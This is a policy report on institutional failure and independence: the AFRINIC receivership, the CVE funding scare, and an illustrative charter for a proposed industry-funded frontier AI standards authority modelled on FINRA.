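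The main dispute concerns Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company that received about 6.3 million addresses from AFRINIC, beginning in 2013. AFRINIC accused it of breaking its service agreement and tried to reclaim the addresses in 2021. Cloud Innovation got a court order blocking this, and many more lawsuits followed. Directors' terms ran out while litigation delayed elections, and by late 2022 too few directors were left to run the registry.

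AFRINIC's own rules provided no way to recover, so a court appointed a receiver, an outsider who manages a company on the court's behalf. *AFRINIC Recent developments impacts and risks* (2025), from the South African internet providers' association ISPA, and AFRINIC's *Latest News & Announcements (2026)* (2026) record much of what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | A court appoints a receiver, and AFRINIC appeals |
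| October 2024 | The Supreme Court restores the appointment and allows two months for elections |
| February 2025 | A new receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, takes over with a deadline of 25 April |
| June 2025 | AFRINIC holds an election and then annuls it over suspected misuse of powers of attorney |
| July 2025 | Cloud Innovation asks the court to close AFRINIC |
| September 2025 | Members elect a board |
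| August 2026 | The board, with the receiver's consent, chooses a chief executive to start in January 2027 |

The court set end dates, but missing them had no automatic consequence. The ruling published by NRO (2024) set a deadline that passed in December 2024 without an election. Four days before the June 2025 vote, Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) suggested that the legal conflicts might be ending. That vote failed, and ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) gave the next deadline as 30 September.

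AFRINIC had a reserve before the crisis, and Mauritian insolvency law provided for receivership. Everything else was improvised, including the voting arrangements and the division of power between the new board and the receiver. The lack of a plan cost AFRINIC money and delayed its financial reporting. AFRINIC says the litigation has consumed millions of dollars. After the 2025 election, its board and receiver reported that members had still not approved the 2021 accounts and that the financial reports for 2022 to 2024 were not yet ready to publish.

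The crisis was still unresolved in December 2026. Dabee had applied to end the receivership, and Cloud Innovation had objected. In May the court allowed ICANN to join the closure case (AFRINIC, 2026). CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* reported in November, relying partly on an unnamed judge, that the court had reinstated the petition and expected to take it up in February 2027. AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation also disputed whether the company is a member. *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026) described an official extract that dates its membership from 9 October 2026. The company says a June 2025 court order required the entry, while AFRINIC has demanded its removal.

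### New rules for replacing a registry

The rules for regional registries, which date from June 2001, list ten criteria for recognising a registry but contain no procedure for withdrawing recognition, as Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* explains. The Number Resource Organization (NRO), through which the five registries cooperate, has been revising them. Its advisory council sent a recommended draft to its executive council in July 2026 after two public consultations, according to ARIN's *ASO AC Delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026). The executive council still had to review the draft, so the new rules were not yet in force when the NRO published the draft in September.

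Under the draft, ICANN and the registries must first write a rehabilitation plan for a registry that seriously breaks the rules, and give it time to recover. ICANN may withdraw recognition only if two thirds of the other registries, meaning three of the four, support this. It must then publish its reasons and a transition plan.

The draft provides for a temporary emergency operator if a registry suddenly breaks down. An earlier version required unanimity to bring one in. The new version requires the agreement of ICANN and two thirds of the registries, and the failing registry can also ask for help. The arrangement can last up to 90 days.

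These rules would have solved part of AFRINIC's problem. An emergency operator could keep address records available, although CADE's *NRO Publishes Preliminary Assessment on RIR Governance Reforms* warned in 2025 that this would take complex technical and legal coordination. But AFRINIC's main problem was the lack of a legitimate board, which an operator cannot supply. Ninety days is also very short compared with a receivership that was still running more than three years after a court first ordered it. And if a Mauritian court closed AFRINIC, the liquidator would answer to that court, not to the NRO.

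### The CVE catalogue

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that people discussing or repairing a flaw know they mean the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs it under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its funding for the CVE program would end the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that the $57.8 million contract had an 11-month option, running until 16 March 2026.

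That option was the only part of a contingency plan in place. The catalogue had no agreed successor, and people began creating their own within hours. Some members of the CVE board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation, whose website was less than a day old and contained only the announcement, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). Luxembourg's computer emergency team launched a decentralised numbering scheme at about the same time, as The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported.

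MITRE's terms already let anyone copy the existing records. But MITRE owns the CVE name, and new numbers need central coordination. If two organisations gave the same number to different flaws, a company might repair one and believe it had repaired the other. National databases would not easily replace CVE either. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean research school, thought Singapore could host a mirrored copy but would still depend heavily on foreign catalogues for the contents.

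The service never stopped, so the immediate harm was mostly alarm and emergency work. The scare also encouraged duplication. Private firms reserved blocks of numbers, and the European Union launched its own database, though EU law had already called for one. Much of this was avoidable because the contract stated its end date. A rule that started the plan six months before expiry would have given everyone notice in October 2024.

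CISA officials promised to support the CVE programme in August 2025. Energy Central's commentary *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* claimed that the CVE Foundation had found enough money to take over the programme but that CISA did not want to give it up. If so, the foundation could not take over with money alone, because it had no right to the contract, the name or the registry.

CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. Brumfield (2026) reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, citing unnamed sources, that the catalogue now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. Even members of the CVE board could not see the terms, according to daily.dev's summary (2026) of the article. Outsiders therefore cannot check when the new arrangement ends or whether it provides for a handover.

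Some members of Congress wanted to put the programme on a firmer basis by writing CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). The amendment did not reach a vote in the House, and CISA warned that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, August 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A statute would make it harder for CISA to withdraw, but it would also tie the catalogue more closely to one government.

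In September 2026 CISA published its own plan for the programme, covering governance and record quality. By then the catalogue had added more than 67,000 flaws that year and was forecast to add 96,000 over the full year, partly because AI helps researchers find them (O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports experts' complaints that CISA had not released its baseline measurements, which makes it hard for outsiders to write a trigger based on poor performance. The reported budget change makes a sudden loss of funding less likely, but the catalogue still has no public plan for a successor.

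### When a funder causes the failure

If a clause starts a takeover by a successor when money runs short, a large funder can trigger it by leaving. Suppose a body spends $20 million a year, gets 60% of it from one company and has $12 million in reserve. If the company leaves, the reserve shrinks by $1 million a month. If the takeover starts when the reserve falls to six months' spending, or $10 million, it begins after two months. If the company also influences the successor, it can move the standards there without winning a vote to amend the charter.

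Lowering the trigger to $3 million would give the body nine months to find other funders, but it would leave the successor with much less money if the search failed. Two triggers work better than one here. The early trigger starts a search for funds and an independent review, and the later one allows the transfer.

Lawsuits can also paralyze a body. According to AFRINIC's *Communiqué* (2025), Cloud Innovation's lawsuits caused much of the registry's paralysis, and the company then asked the court to close the registry and appoint a liquidator of the company's choice. Cloud Innovation argues that liquidation is the only way to protect the networks that rely on AFRINIC. The court has not decided who is right. Still, a company in a long dispute with the registry was able to seek its closure by citing a failure that the dispute had helped to cause.

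A charter can reduce this danger by denying the funder any benefit. It could bar a company that stopped paying in the previous three years from declaring the failure, choosing the successor, sitting on its board or buying its assets. The bar has to cover subsidiaries and paid allies too. The NRO's *RIR Governance Document* has a useful definition of control, which includes power held "directly or indirectly" and "whether through ownership, by contract, or otherwise". Yet a secret promise of future work would be hard to prove. In an industry with only a few large funders, the successor may also need money from the very company that caused the shortage.

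The successor should have no vote on whether the original body has failed, since it would gain from that finding. The registry draft relies on the other registries to restrain ICANN, which is sensible as long as they are independent of the dispute. Any two of the four other registries can block a removal. This protects a registry from a hasty decision, but two friendly registries could also use it to shield one that deserves to lose its recognition.

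Emergency rules also need protection from the people who use them. The NRO's draft *RIR Governance Document Version 3* (2026) forbids amendments while an emergency operator is at work or a removal is pending. This stops anyone from lowering the threshold during a dispute, but it also prevents correcting a real mistake in the rules. A standards body could add a right to take back its work if it replaces the lost income before the emergency powers end.

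None of these clauses stops a creditor from asking a court to close the body. But if a separate trust already owns the certification mark and the registry, a liquidator cannot sell them to the company that forced the closure. Like a consent holder, the trust needs trustees and income independent of the funders.

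## A charter for the proposed frontier AI standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards for the most capable AI models, including their own. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. No charter had appeared by early December 2026, so the founders can still decide how far to separate their money from the body's decisions.

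### From a federal plan to a private one

The idea came from the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a US standards body under federal oversight. Industry would supply most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. It would work in stages:

1. The body sets score thresholds on a group of benchmarks. A model that reaches them counts as a frontier model.
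2. The developer voluntarily submits such a model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

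The Trump administration was considering a similar body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI had a practical reason to want one, since a permanent body with published tests would make government decisions about their models easier to predict. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had gone too far.

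The federal version then stalled because a draft executive order had too little support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The three companies were already talking to each other, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates their discussions to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

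Stan lists three tasks for the authority: setting standards for tests before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The working group has discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives. The companies have not announced what the authority could do to a developer that broke its rules, who would sit on its board, how they would divide the costs or who could amend its charter. Apart from OpenAI's confirmation, most of what is public comes from unnamed sources, and the plan may change before launch.

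AI developers already have a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. Its board consists of representatives of its member companies, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. A new authority with the same kind of board would be no more independent of its members, even though it would have more tasks.

### How FINRA works

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates about 3,200 US brokerage firms and the 630,000 people registered with them. Federal law requires most brokers to join, so a firm that dislikes a FINRA rule can't leave and keep trading.

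Brokers pay for most of FINRA's work. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts operating revenue at $1.66 billion, of which 60% came from regulatory fees, 23% from charges for particular services, and 17% from work for other regulators. FINRA can spend fines only on specific purposes, such as investor education, which weakens any incentive to fine firms to raise money.

In 2025 FINRA's board also returned $150 million to member firms, about 13% of that year's regulatory fees before the rebate. The rebate was reasonable in that trading and industry revenues had been higher than expected and FINRA aims to break even over time. But the firms that received the money had representatives on the board that approved it.

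That board has 22 members: ten industry governors, 11 public governors and the chief executive. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the other three, and all the public governors, from its nominating committee's list. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. If all 22 members vote, the ten industry governors need two more votes for a majority. The current chair, Scott Curtis of Raymond James Financial, is an industry governor.

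A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory body, but may have worked in the industry before. FINRA's listed public governors include a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. People with that background know how brokers work, and a past job is poor evidence of how someone will vote. But *FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, argues that public governors who share the industry's outlook may provide only a "veneer of investor protection". When the board had 24 members, PIABA raised concerns about five of the 13 public governors, according to Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds*. If all five had voted with the ten industry governors, together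 they would have had 15 of the 24 votes.

Under FINRA's *Article XVI Procedure for Adopting Amendments to By-Laws*, a majority of the governors in office must adopt an amendment, a majority of the member firms that vote within 30 days must approve it, and then the SEC must approve it. The member firms, which fund FINRA, can therefore block a reform of their regulator but can't pass one alone.

The SEC has similar power over FINRA's other rules. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC 45 days from publication to approve a change, reject it or open proceedings, and the SEC can usually extend this by another 45 days. Proceedings can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the change counts as approved, whereas a fundamental amendment at ICANN fails if community groups ignore it. Changes to fees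 take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

### What the model loses without the SEC

| Feature of FINRA | What makes it work | What a private AI authority would have |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires most brokers to join | Companies that choose to join and may leave |
| Fees | A broker needs membership to stay in business | Contracts or donations |
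| Public majority on the board | A by-law that nobody can change without the SEC | A by-law that its own voters can change |
| Control of rules | The SEC can reject or rewrite them | No outside approval unless the charter requires it |
| Penalties | FINRA can expel firms and bar people from the industry | Loss of a certificate or of membership |

The balance of seats is the easiest feature to copy, but it gives much less protection without oversight like the SEC's, because the AI companies could promise a public majority at the launch and remove it a year later. FINRA's penalties are harder to reproduce. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people and expelled one firm, whereas a developer that lost a private certificate could keep selling its model unless customers or the law required the certificate.

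The authority would also need access to unreleased models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that outside evaluators now get such access one release at a time, at a company's discretion and under a confidentiality agreement. A membership contract could require a company to grant access for as long as it remained a member.

### The dispute over self-regulation

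The companies have good arguments for starting without the government. The risks they want to test for are already here, and a private body can begin work before Congress agrees on a law. The companies also have the engineers and the computing power. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also supports a stronger federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and does not present industry standards as a substitute for public institutions.

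Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). But about two weeks later Meta accepted some outside scrutiny by signing a voluntary White House accord that provides for internal and external audits and oversight by company boards (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Six companies signed it (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Someone will have to decide which auditors are qualified to do those audits, and the planned authority is meant to certify auditors. If Meta stayed out of the authority, it could choose auditors by its own criteria and would pay nothing towards the shared tests.

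Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the dominant companies decide who writes them. Hassabis's plan would exempt less capable models, which answers part of his complaint. But the body would also set the capability threshold, so a smaller company could become subject to its rivals' rules as soon as it built a competitive model.

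Other critics would accept a self-regulatory body only as part of a larger system. Graham Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue for a narrow role under public oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* calls for enforceable standards and treats companies' voluntary commitments as a start. Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI. Hassabis's proposal supports part of their case, because it relied on the federal oversight that the September plan leaves out.

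In their July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy doubted that the public would trust a body that measured only the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They would let companies pay for shared testing tools, but wanted no AI company's money to fund the people who define "safe". That would be a stronger safeguard than a public majority on the board, though someone outside the industry would have to pay those people's salaries every year.

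### Independence tests in law

Lawmakers have tried to define independence for organisations that evaluate AI. The spring 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A certificate would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits over harm. The attorney general would have had to consider each applicant's independence from the AI industry, and could have withdrawn approval if a material change compromised it.

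FINRA's test for public governors applies to individuals, while the Californian test applied to the whole organisation. A charter needs both. If one AI company supplied 60% of an authority's income, every director might still pass a test of personal business ties. An authority with many small funders could still have a board full of people on leave from one developer. Someone also needs to apply both tests again after the launch, when funders and directors change.

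California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an outside audit. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The authority's incident reports would therefore overlap with this duty, while its certified auditors would provide audits that the law does not require. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

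### An illustrative charter

The following charter is this report's own example, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not proposed it. It assumes an authority that spends $100 million a year and has $75 million in reserve. The three companies each pay $25 million, smaller developers pay $5 million between them, and philanthropies and governments provide $20 million.

1. *Funding.* A company can end its contract only by giving two years' notice, and it pays its full fee until then. No company may supply more than 25% of the budget. Company fees pay for testing and administration. Money from outside the industry pays the people who write the standards.
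2. *Appointments.* The companies elect three of the nine directors. An outside panel appoints the other six, and also every member of the technical committee that decides the standards. These appointees serve single six-year terms, and two of the six directors' terms end every two years. None of the appointees may have worked for an AI developer or directly owned its shares in the past three years. Five organisations that take no money from AI companies each choose one member of the panel.
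3. *Amendment.* Changing any of these four rules takes six months' public notice, the votes of six directors and the written consent of an independent trust. If the trust does not reply within 90 days, the amendment fails.
4. *Failure.* The trust owns the authority's name, certification mark, register of certified models and secret tests, and licenses them to the authority. When the reserve falls below six months' spending, outside reviewers start to look for new money and prepare a successor. The trust moves the licence to a successor agreed in advance if the reserve falls below three months' spending, or if an arbitrator finds a serious breach of the charter that the board has not corrected within 90 days. A company that stopped paying in the previous three years has no say in the transfer.

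Amendments require six votes because, at seven, the three company directors could block a reform that all the others support. The companies are contract partners rather than legal members because members of a non-profit may have rights to vote on its charter or to dissolve it.

A weakness of this charter is that the three founders would write it, and so would choose the five organisations that choose the panel. They could ask an established institution, such as a national academy of sciences, to choose the five instead, but no clause can require this before the charter exists.

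### The largest payer leaves

Suppose Google, one of three companies tied as the largest payers, gives notice after the authority refuses to certify a model. Under the funding rule, Google owes another $50 million over two years. After that, the reserve has to cover a gap of $25 million a year. The table shows what happens if the authority finds no new money and keeps spending at the same rate.

| Event | Reserve reaches six months' spending | Reserve reaches three months' spending | Reserve runs out |
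|---|---|---|---|
| One founder leaves with notice | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
| One founder breaks its contract and stops paying | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| All three leave with notice | After 2 years 4 months | After 2 years 8 months | After 3 years |
| All three break their contracts | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 1 year |

Four years should be long enough to replace one payer or shrink the authority in an orderly way. But the cap on each company's share makes shrinking more painful than it looks. If B is the new budget in millions of dollars, the remaining two founders can each pay at most a quarter of B, and other sources still provide 25:

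B = 25 + 2 × 0.25B, so B = 50

Losing a company that paid a quarter of the budget therefore halves what the authority can spend in the long run. The authority could suspend the cap for a few years, but the two remaining founders would then each supply a third of a $75 million budget and have more power to threaten it. Recruiting a fourth large developer would be better, if one wanted to join.

The contract can also require Google to keep submitting its models during the notice period, though not to give candid advice about the tests.

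### The payers seek an amendment together

Suppose the three founders want five of the nine board seats. Their three directors propose the change, which needs six votes, so three of the other six directors must support it. If only two do, the proposal fails. If the board approves it, the trust must still consent. The six months' notice gives staff, smaller developers and the press time to object.

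The companies would have a better chance of gaining control if they all gave notice of leaving on the same day. The directors and trustees would then have to choose between an authority that the companies control and one that may have no large payers in two years. The funding rule keeps the companies paying while the directors and trustees decide, and the failure rule prevents the companies from taking the certification mark with them. Some trustees might still give way to keep the staff and the testing programme together.

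No clause stops the companies from founding a second authority with looser rules. Because they make some of the world's most widely used models, the second authority's mark could become familiar within months. The trust's ownership of the old mark would give the original authority a strong position only if customers or a law required that mark.

### A legislature threatens the budget

A purely private authority has no levy for Congress to block, but it may receive public grants. If the US government provided $10 million of the $20 million that comes from outside the industry, Congress could threaten to end the grant unless the authority dropped a test. On paper, the authority would lose only 10% of its budget, and its reserve could cover the loss for seven and a half years.

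The rule that protects standards writers from company money makes losing the grant more serious. The grant pays half the writers' costs, and the charter forbids the authority to replace it with company fees. If the reserve came from those fees, the authority could not spend it on the writers either. The founders would need to build a separate reserve for them with money from outside the industry. That reserve would have to hold $30 million to replace the full $10 million a year for three years.

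The danger grows if a law later turns the companies' fees into a levy. The companies could no longer threaten to stop paying, but Congress could interrupt all $75 million a year at once, as if all three founders had broken their contracts. The House committee's threat against US accounting standards lasted about four months in 2025. An interruption of that length would take $25 million from this authority's reserve, reducing it to the level at which reviewers start looking for a successor. Keeping the old contracts as a fallback would help.

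Congress could also leave the budget alone and pass a law forbidding federal agencies from relying on the authority's certificates. A private charter cannot override a statute, and an elected legislature may have good reasons to reject a standard.

### A majority of the board comes to favour the payers

The three company directors need the votes of two of the six outside directors to reach a majority of five. Two outside directors may vote with them because they hope for jobs in the industry later, or because they become convinced that the tests are delaying useful products.

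The appointments rule stops the majority from setting the standards, since the board neither chooses the technical committee nor votes on its texts. The majority's five votes are also one short of the six needed to amend the charter. But an ordinary majority can still choose the chief executive and set the budget. It could cut the testing team from 60 engineers to 20, leaving the committee to write standards that the authority can't check. As long as the majority breached no clause, the arbitrator would have no ground for a transfer.

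To close this gap, the charter could require the trust's consent to cut the testing budget by more than 10%. The trust would then be something like a second board and would need staff who understand testing.

Replacing the two directors could also take a long time, since someone who joined the majority soon after appointment might stay for nearly six years. A hostile or careless panel could do damage much faster. Two of the outside seats fall vacant every two years, so a single round of appointments could add two friendly directors to the companies' three, enough for a majority. If the companies had no seats, the board would have six directors, and the panel would need two rounds to fill a majority of four. The three seats let the companies see how the authority spends their money, but a non-voting observer's seat would do that too.

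### What the charter costs

Changes to the four protected rules would take at least six months, and up to nine if the trust took all the time allowed. That is tolerable for rules on seats and money but far too slow for the tests, which Hassabis suggested updating perhaps every quarter, so the charter leaves the tests to the technical committee. Even on the committee, members who must ask developers for explanations will often work more slowly than developers who know the answers.

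The three-year bar on former employees deprives the committee of the most expertise, because it excludes people who left developers recently. Cutting it to one year would admit many more people, but an engineer could then leave a developer in January and vote on the developer's testing duties the following winter. As a compromise, the authority could hire recent leavers as staff, who could explain how a model works but would have no vote.

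The authority would also need a lot of independent money. If the trust needed $1 million a year and spent 4% of its endowment annually, donors outside the industry would have to give it $25 million before the authority opened. Governments and philanthropies would have to provide another $20 million every year. If they gave only $5 million, the authority could employ only a quarter of the planned standards writers, however much the companies offered.

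### Whether the companies would sign

The founders would probably accept some of these terms. Hassabis has already proposed independent experts on the board and substantial funding from industry, and $25 million a year for two years is a small commitment for companies of this size. The founders have more reason to resist a technical committee on which they have no votes, and a trust that can give the mark they jointly financed to someone else. FINRA's member firms are legally required to join, yet they have ten of the 22 board seats and a vote on the by-laws. The illustrative charter offers companies that join voluntarily three of nine seats, and they can vote on amendments only through those three directors.

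A company that signs also accepts restrictions that its competitors can avoid. It may hold back a finished model for 30 days while a developer outside the authority releases one immediately. The contracts could reduce this problem by taking effect only after, say, five of the largest developers have signed. No company would then be bound alone, although Meta or another reluctant company could delay the launch by refusing to sign.

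Antitrust law gives the founders one reason to accept more independence. When competitors agree on what must happen before a release, a smaller rival may sue them for restricting competition. A private authority would lack the SEC supervision that helps protect FINRA from such suits. Since 2004, US law has limited the damages against standards bodies that have open and balanced procedures and a right of appeal. That limit does not cover the companies taking part, but balanced procedures would also make Cohere's accusation harder to sustain.

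Without a legal duty, the companies would probably choose a weaker charter that gives public directors a majority but also gives the companies votes on the technical committee and lets the founders control amendments. Outsiders have the most bargaining power before the launch, while the companies still need respected people to lend the authority their names. A candidate for chief executive could refuse the job until the founders had published the charter and given an independent body a veto over changes to it.

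A modest law could give companies a reason to fund an independent authority without creating a new regulator. The White House was weighing whether to make its accord on audits binding, according to Open Magazine. If the law accepted audits only from auditors certified by a body that met an independence test, developers would need such a body to exist. If they refused to pay for one, they would have no recognised audit, or would have to use whatever auditor the government chose for them.
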